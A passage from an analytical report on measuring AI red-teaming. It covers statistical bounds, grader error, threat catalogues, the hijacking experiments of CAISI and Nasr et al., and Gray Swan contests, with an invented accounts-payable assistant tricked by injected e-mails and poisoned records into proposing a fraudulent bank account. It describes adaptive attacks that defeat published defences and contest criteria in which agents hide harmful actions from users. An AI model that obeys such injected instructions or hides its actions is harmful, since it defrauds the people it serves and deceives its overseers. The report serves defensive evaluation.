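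A test with no failures can still provide evidence about how likely failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each input is to cause the bad output, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolates from the most dangerous inputs to larger sets of queries. When attempts have different chances of success, the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), so a few risky inputs can account for most of the risk. The paper's forecasts of misuse across 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide for a company deciding whether to buy a control, but such a forecast is better than treating zero observed failures as zero risk.

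All these methods assume that later attacks resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. A clerk who spots one strange request may examine the next more closely, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, can raise that chance, but only experiments can show by how much. The bound from 60 failed attacks covers only attacks drawn from the same pool, and an attacker can use others.

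### Multiplying the stages of a chain

A team may test each stage of an attack chain separately because the stages involve different people and systems. Suppose an e-mail has a 30% chance of success at each of three stages: getting past the gateway, fooling the assistant and fooling the clerk. If the outcomes are independent, the whole chain succeeds 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

But the same features may help an e-mail at every stage. If three well-made e-mails in ten pass all three stages and the other seven fail at every stage, each stage has a success rate of 30%, and so does the whole chain. That is 11 times the estimate that assumes the stages are independent. A feature can also help at one stage and hurt at another. A long hidden instruction, for example, might steer the assistant well but produce an odd summary that makes the clerk suspicious. In the extreme case, no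 e-mail passes all three stages. Based on the separate tests alone, the chain's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

The stage success rates can be multiplied to estimate the overall rate if each later rate is measured on attempts that passed the earlier stages. The company's 2% estimate met this condition. If the team had measured the clerk's approval rate with proposals it wrote itself, the product might be wrong. It would do better to save the proposals the assistant made during the attack and show the clerk a random sample of them.

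### Starting from an assumed breach

An assumed-breach test starts partway along the chain. The host gives the team what an earlier step would have provided, such as a poisoned e-mail already in the mailbox or an employee's login. The team can then make enough attempts to learn about the later defences, instead of spending most of its time on a gateway that blocks nearly everything.

The result is a conditional rate, the chance of success given that the earlier step worked. If 20% of planted e-mails lead to a payment and half of such e-mails would have passed the gateway, the whole chain succeeds 10% of the time. The planted e-mails have to resemble the ones that would get through, because the team learns little about the clerk's ordinary work from an obvious fake that the gateway would have stopped.

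When an attacker starts from an assumed breach and still fails, the result is stronger evidence for the defenses than a failure from outside, because the attacker was given the earlier steps. A success from the same position is weaker evidence of a workable attack than a success from outside, since it proves only the later part of the path. Both conclusions depend on a starting point written down before the test.

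### When the grader makes mistakes

Automated tests often use a grader, a program that classifies each attempt as a success or a failure and may be another language model. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the grader detects 90% of real successes but wrongly reports 3% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, it would report 18 of the 20 real successes, along with about 29 of the 980 failures. About 62% of the 47 reported successes would therefore be false.

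The grader in this example is right almost 97% of the time, but most of the successes it reports are false alarms because failed attempts outnumber successful ones by 49 to 1. If half of all attempts really succeeded, only about 3% of the reported successes would be false. A given false-alarm rate therefore distorts the result more as defences improve.

In the general formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected reported rate is the share of real successes caught times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of real failures. Here it is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98, or 4.7%. A new defence that halved the true rate to 1% would lower the reported rate only to 3.9%, so managers might conclude that it had hardly worked.

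A grader's errors can also differ between products. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But it reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. They also cite researchers whose graders often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models.

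A person can check 47 reported successes in an afternoon and throw out the false ones. Finding the two the grader missed is harder because they are among more than 950 reported failures, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain neither. It is easier to give the grader known successes and count how many it catches. The accounts-payable team can largely avoid the problem by searching for its marker account and code.

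### Whether the test measures the right thing

More attempts can narrow a statistical bound, but they cannot correct a badly chosen test. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, uses the term construct validity for whether a procedure accurately measures what its designers intended. In a scenario test, this depends on whether the scenario represents the threat and whether the success criterion measures the loss. Testers also need to ask whether the result applies outside the test.

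Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts matched the threat poorly. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and no reasonable reading of the relevant policies would forbid an assistant to answer it. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine could receive a high attack success rate without having done anything clearly wrong.

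A less obvious weakness of the food manufacturer's test is that its supplier is invented. A clerk who gets an odd request from the real packaging supplier may ring an accountant there whom she has known for years. She knows nobody at the test supplier, so the attack may look easier than it is. The team could reduce this problem by asking a real supplier to take part.

A criterion can be precise and still measure nothing useful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Counting the assistant's proposals would be a milder version of the same mistake. Even checking the Friday payment list doesn't quite measure the loss, since the bank might question the payment, or the supplier might complain early enough for the company to recover the money.

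Results from a copy may not carry over to the live assistant if the copy has a smaller records store or different permissions. They may also not hold after a model update. Every wording that worked before may fail on the new version, and one that failed may work, so the old upper bound no longer applies. Keller and colleagues list how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards as one of the field's open problems.

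### The "security theatre" criticism

Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies or regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. They examined 104 research papers and six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat.

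Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what an attacker should be able to do. In exercises with tight time limits, some participants kept returning to the kinds of attack that worked easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, and outsiders could not tell whether the problems had gone away. Feffer and colleagues warn that the practice could become "approval-stamping", in which a company says that it has red-teamed a model and does nothing more. Internal teams may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while external teams that would recommend it often have no power to enforce it.

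Their own evidence also favours red-teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose. They object to relying on red-teaming alone and want audits and impact assessments alongside it.

Majumdar and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call red-teaming "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They propose widening the practice so that red teams question a project from its first proposal to its retirement, with help from legal, management and risk staff. Monitoring would continue after launch because no earlier test can anticipate everything. A wider exercise would be more likely to find something like the food manufacturer's nightly archive, but it would also be harder to define,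 and a vague definition is one of Feffer and colleagues' objections.

A different reply is that a successful attack is an existence proof. A team that finds one way to divert a payment has learned something valuable, even if it tried only a small part of the possible attacks. This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to find flaws, but it doesn't help a company that found none and wants to call its assistant safe.

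A written scenario removes much of the vagueness because it fixes the attacker, loss and success criterion before the test. It doesn't make anyone act on the result, but the company could address that by deciding beforehand how it would respond to each result. For instance, it might make call-backs compulsory if clerks approve more than one fraudulent change in ten. If no result could change any decision, the criticism is fair however skilled the team is. The six cases cannot show how many companies run such exercises, because they mostly concern model developers and date from before 2024.

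### What a report must state

There is little official guidance on reporting red-team results. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, reproducible AI testing as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

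Feffer and colleagues propose that a report give, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues would add a precise definition of what the team measured and the grader's error rates for each system and attack method. The summary that managers read must also state the test's limits, because "The assistant passed red-teaming" leaves out what they need to judge the result. The table combines these items with those that follow from the statistics, using invented results for the automated part of the accounts-payable test.

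| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an outside fraud group get the assistant to propose its account number? |
| System | Copy of the assistant; model version, settings, permissions and test date |
| Attacker | No login; the team had read the system prompt |
| Starting point | E-mail already in the mailbox; gateway not tested |
| Attempts | 60: six wordings, ten runs each, numbers fixed in advance |
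| Success criterion | Marker account appears in the change queue |
| Result | 0 of 60, with results for each wording |
| Uncertainty | Upper bound 4.9% if all runs are independent; 39% if only the wordings are |
| Grading | Exact search for the marker; no automated judgement |
| Left untested | Adaptive attacks, the archive route and the clerk's decision |
| Resources | Two testers for nine days; $1,200 in model fees |
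| Other evaluations | Last year's penetration test of the mail gateway |
| Action | Call-backs for all changes of bank details; the finance manager is responsible |
| Expiry | Repeat after any change to the model, tools or permissions |

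## Comparisons of catalogues: coverage and consistency

A team needs a list of possible attacks to say what its test left out, and it usually uses a threat catalogue such as ATLAS. Some researchers have checked how complete these catalogues are, and others have checked whether different people give the same attack the same label. The researchers compare documents with each other or with records of what attackers did, without attacking any systems themselves. They can find gaps in a catalogue this way, but they can't tell whether organisations that use it are safer.

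"Coverage" can mean the share of techniques a team has tried, the share of known threats that a framework addresses, or the share of techniques for which a security product has at least one detection rule.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents pass work to one another and may share tools and memory. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to such systems, grouped into nine categories. For each threat, they gave a framework 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, or 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as covered if the score was at least 2.

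The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative covered 65.3% of the items, ATLAS 52.8%, and NIST's AI RMF 48.7%. ATLAS and the AI RMF differ by only about eight items, which is odd, since ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques and the AI RMF is general advice on managing risk. The gap is probably small because indirect guidance counts as coverage. If only a score of 3 counted, coverage would fall to 9.8% for ATLAS and 14.5% for the OWASP list.

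The totals also depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Injection has seven items, while data leakage and non-determinism (a model's tendency to respond differently to the same input) have 34 each. Injection therefore makes up less than 4% of a framework's total. But it may be the most important category for a company whose assistant reads mail from strangers, and ATLAS tied for first in that category, with an average score of 2.14.

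Nguyen and colleagues write in the abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, but the scores don't fit this claim. The OWASP list averaged 2.16 for identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 58% of the items in that category scored 2 or 3. The scores do show that no category averaged as much as 1.6 across all 16 frameworks.

The method section doesn't give the number of scorers or how often they agreed. The scale has three points with a threshold in the middle, so one person could easily score as "indirect" what another would score as "minimal", and a few dozen such differences would reorder the middle of the table. The study is a reasonable guide to which subjects the frameworks neglect, but the decimal places in its figures mean very little.

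### Threats written by a language model

Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to write the first version of the threat list. They began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and prompted the model to look for threats to each component and explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed them and revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.

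That review can establish that a threat is plausible, but a threat can pass it without anyone carrying out the attack. The prompts may also have encouraged padding, because a model that has to explain why every threat is special to multi-agent systems will produce an explanation. Many of the detailed entries, including those on storage volumes, software gateways and tool registries, give the same explanation, that a compromised component affects every agent sharing it. The list therefore contains far fewer separate ideas than entries.

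Some of the entries are still useful. One concerns approval systems that automatically approve a request if nobody answers in time. An attacker submits a risky request on a Friday, the two-hour limit expires, and the action goes ahead before anyone reviews it on Monday. The food manufacturer pays its suppliers on Fridays, so its red team should ask whether the change queue ever approves a request by default. An administrator can check the setting, so it doesn't matter much whether the idea came from a model or a person.

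Generated threats are better for suggesting questions like this than for measuring frameworks. Missing a question does little harm if people are also looking for threats, but a padded list distorts every percentage calculated from it.

To test whether models write good scenarios, researchers could have a model and an experienced red team write scenarios for the same system, then have a second team try them all without knowing who wrote which. The number of scenarios that ended in a real loss would be a much better measure than an expert's opinion of how plausible they sound. Nguyen and colleagues did not do this, and their study can't show whether generated scenarios are as good as a competent team's.

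### What ATLAS leaves out

Two other comparisons name specific gaps in ATLAS. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, sorted known attacks into 11 types, some with subtypes, and looked for each in ATLAS and in NIST's attack taxonomy. They found five attacks that ATLAS did not list:

- **Attribute inference:** deducing a private fact about a person in the training data.
- **Property inference:** deducing a general feature of the training data, such as the proportion of records from one group.
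- **Prompt stealing:** working out a prompt from the output it produced.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning:** training a model further in order to weaken its safeguards.
- **Rowhammer:** changing stored values by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells of a memory chip.

None of these would help a fraud group divert a payment through the food manufacturer's assistant. They matter more to a hospital that trains a model on patient records, or to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A gap in a catalogue matters only if an attacker could use the missing technique against the system in question.

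Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, so one attack can appear in several places. Model poisoning has three identifiers, and they consider two other entries, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs, to be the same attack listed under different goals. A team that counted identifiers would get credit for three techniques after testing only model poisoning. NIST has a reason to classify by goal, since the goal affects which loss a company should expect, but the repeated entries make the taxonomy a poor basis for calculating a coverage percentage.

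Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared catalogues on broader subjects in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They marked ATLAS "No" for content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems with several agents or tools. They criticised its reliance on documented attacks. They marked Cisco's own framework "Yes" in all seven rows of the table.

Cisco's good score for its own framework isn't surprising, since companies often build a framework because they think the existing ones are incomplete. But the rows match the features that Cisco chose to include, and some of the verdicts on ATLAS are harsh. ATLAS had included an entry for attacks through an agent's tools since 2023, and MITRE added more agent techniques in September 2025, before the report appeared that December, so "Partial" would have been fairer than "No". Chang and colleagues also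 write that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls, although it lists mitigations.

The complaint about content safety is accurate, but the gap comes from a difference in purpose. Of the 112 sub-techniques in Cisco's framework, 25 are kinds of harmful, misleading or confidential content, including profanity and unauthorised medical advice. A catalogue of attacks on computer systems has little reason to list these, and a team testing for payment fraud wouldn't need them.

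ATLAS changes every month, so claims about it go out of date quickly, and some are wrong when published. In March 2026, a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance stated that ATLAS had no tactics for command and control or lateral movement. The ATLAS data file contains both, and MITRE had added Lateral Movement five months earlier. Searching the current file takes about a minute and is worth doing before relying on a reported gap.

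### Does a longer list of techniques mean a more dangerous attacker?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compared the ATT&CK catalogue with real behaviour. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 recorded actions covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

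These people used AI to attack computer systems in general. The study doesn't cover attacks on AI systems, so it can't show how often criminals try to deceive an assistant like the food manufacturer's. It is relevant because it tests the assumption behind many coverage figures that more techniques mean more danger.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques was weakly correlated with this score (0.27), so a straight-line fit would explain about 7% of the variation in scores between accounts. Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation (0.28) with the rest of the score.

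The median account used 16 techniques. The highest-scoring attacker, an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts also used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 was unusual in how it connected the techniques. The group gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ordinary penetration-testing tools and let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. ATT&CK had identifiers for the individual steps but none for this kind of automated coordination.

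Frequency wasn't a good guide to risk either. The most common group of techniques, which covers writing malware and other attack tools, appeared in 69% of accounts. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement between computers, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. A defender who tackled the techniques in order of frequency would reach the more worrying ones late.

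These numbers have several limitations. Anthropic designed the score and gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, which may explain part of that last difference. The score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether an attack would succeed. The sample also excludes people who used other companies' models, people Anthropic didn't catch, and banned accounts with too little detail to map. Still, the weak correlation casts doubt on using the number of techniques as a measure of threat, because it comes from a large sample and a company with no obvious interest in finding it.

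### The same threat under different labels

Coverage figures are comparable only if people label attacks in the same way. The best evidence on this concerns how endpoint detection products, which monitor office computers for signs of intrusion, use ATT&CK. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found that two products can cover the same technique without covering the same real-world threats.

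Commercial threat-detection products contain hundreds of detection rules, most of which the vendor has tagged with one or more ATT&CK techniques. Virkud and colleagues collected the tagged rules of three such products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. The products had rules for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Two of them also gave each rule a risk score, and when only high-risk rules were counted, their coverage fell to 25% and 26%. About half of their apparent coverage had come from rules that analysts would be less likely to act on.

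To compare labels, the researchers looked for named threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a criminal group, that appeared in the rules of more than one product. They found 37, of which nine appeared in all three products. Agreement on the techniques for those nine was generally poor. Some of the differences are justified, because two rules may look for different behaviours of the same malware. But the researchers also found rules that detected overlapping behaviour and had different labels that they considered equally valid. An analyst could therefore reach a different conclusion about an attack depending on which product the company had bought.

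Broad rules can be a cause, as well as careless labelling. One Splunk rule looks for any of several Windows system programs starting PowerShell, a tool for running commands. It has six technique labels belonging to five tactics. Virkud and colleagues attribute this to the rule's breadth, since the technique that applies depends partly on which program started PowerShell, and an intruder might start it at different stages of an attack.

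A single technique can also cover very different attacks. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analyses the results of MITRE's public tests of these products. The same technique was often far more visible to the products in one round than in another because the testers used a different procedure. The paper concludes that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring detection and proposes a finer one based on how each technique is carried out.

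ATLAS probably has the same problems. The accounts-payable team had two possible labels for the hidden instruction and two for the false document in the archive. If two teams ran identical tests and chose different labels, they would report different gaps.

Optional labels cause a further difficulty because people leave them blank. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Nearly all its records have a title, date and description, but contributors fill in the fields for type of harm or cause of failure inconsistently. Incident counts based on those labels would therefore partly reflect which records someone had classified.

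A direct test of consistency would give two analysts the same attack descriptions and have them choose labels separately. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of descriptions to which both labelers gave the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they match on 70% and would match on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The same test would work for comparing a language model with an analyst, which is useful because models can label thousands of actions that no person has time to read.

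Neither of the large studies above provides such a figure for technique labels. Virkud and colleagues compared labels that vendors had already published, and Guru and colleagues don't report how often a second labeller would have agreed with their 13,873 matches. An organisation can run a small agreement study by having two people label the steps of last year's exercises and compare the results. They can then write down a rule for each disagreement, and these rules will probably be more useful than the kappa.

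### How a team can cover 90% and miss the fraud

Suppose the food manufacturer's red team decides that 40 ATLAS techniques could apply to the accounts-payable assistant. It tests 36 of them, one at a time, and reports 90% coverage. The company already blocks the assistant from proposing new bank details while it reads outside mail, so every hidden instruction in a new e-mail fails. One of the four untested techniques is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which the team postponed because MITRE labels it Feasible.

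A criminal posing as the supplier then uses the archive route by sending a false invoice, which the nightly program copies into the records store. The assistant finds it there a few days later. The block on outside mail no longer applies, so the assistant proposes the new account and cites the invoice as a company record. The clerk approves the change, and the company loses $150,000.

This chain uses six techniques: Impersonation, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, AI Agent Tool Invocation, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation and Financial Harm. A team that tested only these six, in order, would have found the fraud while reporting 15% coverage.

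Raising coverage to 100% might not have helped. To test the missing technique by itself, the team could have placed a false document directly in the records store and confirmed that the assistant relied on it. That test would show only that the assistant relies on company records, as the company intends. It would miss the fact that a stranger can create a company record by sending an e-mail, a weakness that lies in the connection between two steps and so has no entry in a list of techniques.

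Techniques can also be combined in far too many sequences to test them all. Forty techniques can form 59,280 ordered sequences of three different techniques (40 × 39 × 38). Most make no sense, because one step doesn't create the conditions for the next. A threat scenario is meant to pick out the few that end in a serious loss, and a coverage percentage doesn't measure how well it does this.

A technique also counts as covered in this percentage whether the team tried one wording or 300. By the formula for failed attempts, a single failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%.

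### Coverage as a planning aid

In this example, the percentage did not show the problem, but the list of techniques behind it would have. One of the four untested techniques involved false content in a data source that an agent searches. Anyone who read that entry would naturally have asked who can write to the records store, and the clerk who corrected the data-flow drawing knew the answer.

The best argument for measuring coverage is that red teams tend to repeat attacks that have worked before, and a map of what they have tried shows the areas they have neglected, in terms that another team or an auditor can look up. It can also show that a whole stage of an attack has gone untested. For the three products that Virkud and colleagues studied, such a map shows almost no rules for the stages before an intruder reaches the victim's computers.

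Gaps in coverage are informative if someone explains them. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and Virkud and colleagues found a likely reason for 51. Rules for some would have caused too many false alarms, for example, and other techniques take place on social media or on systems that the product can't monitor. Forcing vendors to fill those gaps would have raised their scores and made the products worse. A red team with a coverage target is also tempted to fill gaps for the sake of the score, since the easiest way to meet the target is to run one simple test for each missing technique.

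A useful map therefore records more than "tested" or "not tested". The table shows four entries for the accounts-payable assistant, with invented results.

| Technique | Status | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Tested on a copy, from the e-mail to the proposal | 60 attempts with six wordings; none succeeded |
| Impersonation | Tested alone | The gateway delivered 4 of 10 messages |
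| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Not tested | Postponed; find out who can write to the records store |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Not applicable | The assistant keeps nothing between sessions; check again after updates |

The third row is the one a manager should ask about. A manager who saw only the 90% figure would have no reason to ask, and the team could raise that figure to 92.5% by testing any one of the other three missing techniques instead.

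## Controlled experiments and public attack competitions

The upper bound from the food manufacturer's 60 failed attempts doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the assistant and adapts. Controlled experiments can measure how much adapting helps such an attacker. Researchers keep the model and its task the same and change one thing, such as the attack, the number of attempts or the defence. Public competitions lack some of this control, but they attract hundreds of attackers who try their own ideas.

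### CAISI's hijacking study

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes a controlled experiment on agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The tests ran in AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank, each with its own tools. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads while working contains an attack meant to make it carry out a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the second task.

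The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

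Without held-out tasks, the team might only have found wordings that suited the tasks it practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 11% to 81% is a fair measure of what a skilled team added to the published attacks. A company that ran only the standard set would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

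CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, which had an average success rate of 57%. The mildest was to send a harmless e-mail to a stranger. The most elaborate was to e-mail the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Success rates and potential damage both varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious script succeeded often and would give an attacker a base for further attacks. The theft of the files succeeded less often but would do far more harm than a stray e-mail. For the accounts-payable assistant, the rate that matters is how often an attack gets it to propose a false bank account, and this could be far from an average over other tasks.

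When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some attacks must have had very little chance of working however often CAISI repeated them.

CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding new malicious tasks, and released the result as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Bugs like these can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the model, so a team that borrows a benchmark should first check that its scenarios work.

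### Adaptive attacks on published defences

A company can also put a defence around its model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

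They criticise the original tests for using fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Their own attacks were adaptive, and in the automated versions software revised the most promising ones after each response. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%.

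The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive attack counts as successful in a scenario if the search found at least one working text within 800 queries.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
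| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
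| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool requests | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios. A company that used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The comparison is less clean than CAISI's because the search, unlike the template, adapts and gets up to 800 tries. Trying many different texts without learning from the failures would probably have produced some of the rise. But the search seldom needed all 800 tries. Where it succeeded against these two models, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence.

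Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 defences is robust, which is right if robust means able to stop a determined attacker. The defences may still be useful against others. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the attack success rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about half, and might stop a fraud group that gives up after a few tries. Spotlighting left Gemini's ordinary work unharmed, but PIGuard reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, a drop that an accounts-payable department could hardly accept.

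The attackers also had advantages that the fraud group in the accounts-payable scenario lacks. They could see each detector's confidence that a text was an attack. Knowing the defence also helped. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it, which a company's own red team would have from the start.

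Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its tool requests before it reads any outside text. They expected these designs to block their attacks in most of the selected scenarios, so the study is no evidence against them. They add that these designs suit only some tasks. The accounts-payable assistant would be hard to build this way because it can't decide whether to propose new bank details until it has read the supplier's e-mail.

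### Two large competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which volunteers attack anonymised models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first large contest for attacking AI agents, which included direct and indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest on indirect injection alone. The reported spread between models in the 2025 contest comes from Gray Swan's own summary.

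| | Agent contest | Indirect-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot round |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants successfully attacked every model in both contests. In the later one, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 17 times that rate. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, who didn't know which model they were facing, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and the 2025 contest gave a similar result. A company therefore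 can't assume that the most capable model is the safest one to connect to its mailbox.

The absolute rates depend heavily on what the organisers counted. In the later contest, participants could try an attack and read the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Both figures are valid, but a reader who doesn't know the denominator could misjudge the success rate by a factor of four.

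The success criterion matters just as much. For an attack to count as successful, Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent to do something harmful and then hide this from the user in its final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about half of those. At the food manufacturer, people read only the proposal in the change queue, not a final answer from the assistant, so the 16% figure would be the better guide to a comparable attack.

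Both contests also tested how well attacks on one model work on others. In the later contest, the 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights this asymmetry. For a red team, attacks collected from a weak model are therefore a poor test of a strong one, and their failure is little evidence that the strong model is secure.

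### Prizes, scoring rules and volunteers

The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to beat a model. This scoring favoured attack templates that worked in many places with small changes. According to Gray Swan's results page, several leaders finished with exactly 924 successes, which is 21 times 44 and may have been the maximum available. Only speed then separated them, and they had no reason to look for a subtler attack.

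Nasr and colleagues ran their own contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The shortest successful attack in each challenge also won $200. Rewarding short attacks encouraged participants to refine them, but a criminal has no reason to prefer a short text to a long one that looks like an ordinary invoice.

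The contest still showed that people can add to automated attacks. Participants as a group beat all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search beat 69%. This comparison somewhat favors the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two beat fewer than the search did.

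In this contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard detector in place and 9.3% of the time without it. The detector only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. The difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because people reached the defended version after learning what worked on the undefended one. In a laboratory test, researchers can send the same attacks to both versions, but contest volunteers choose which version to attack.

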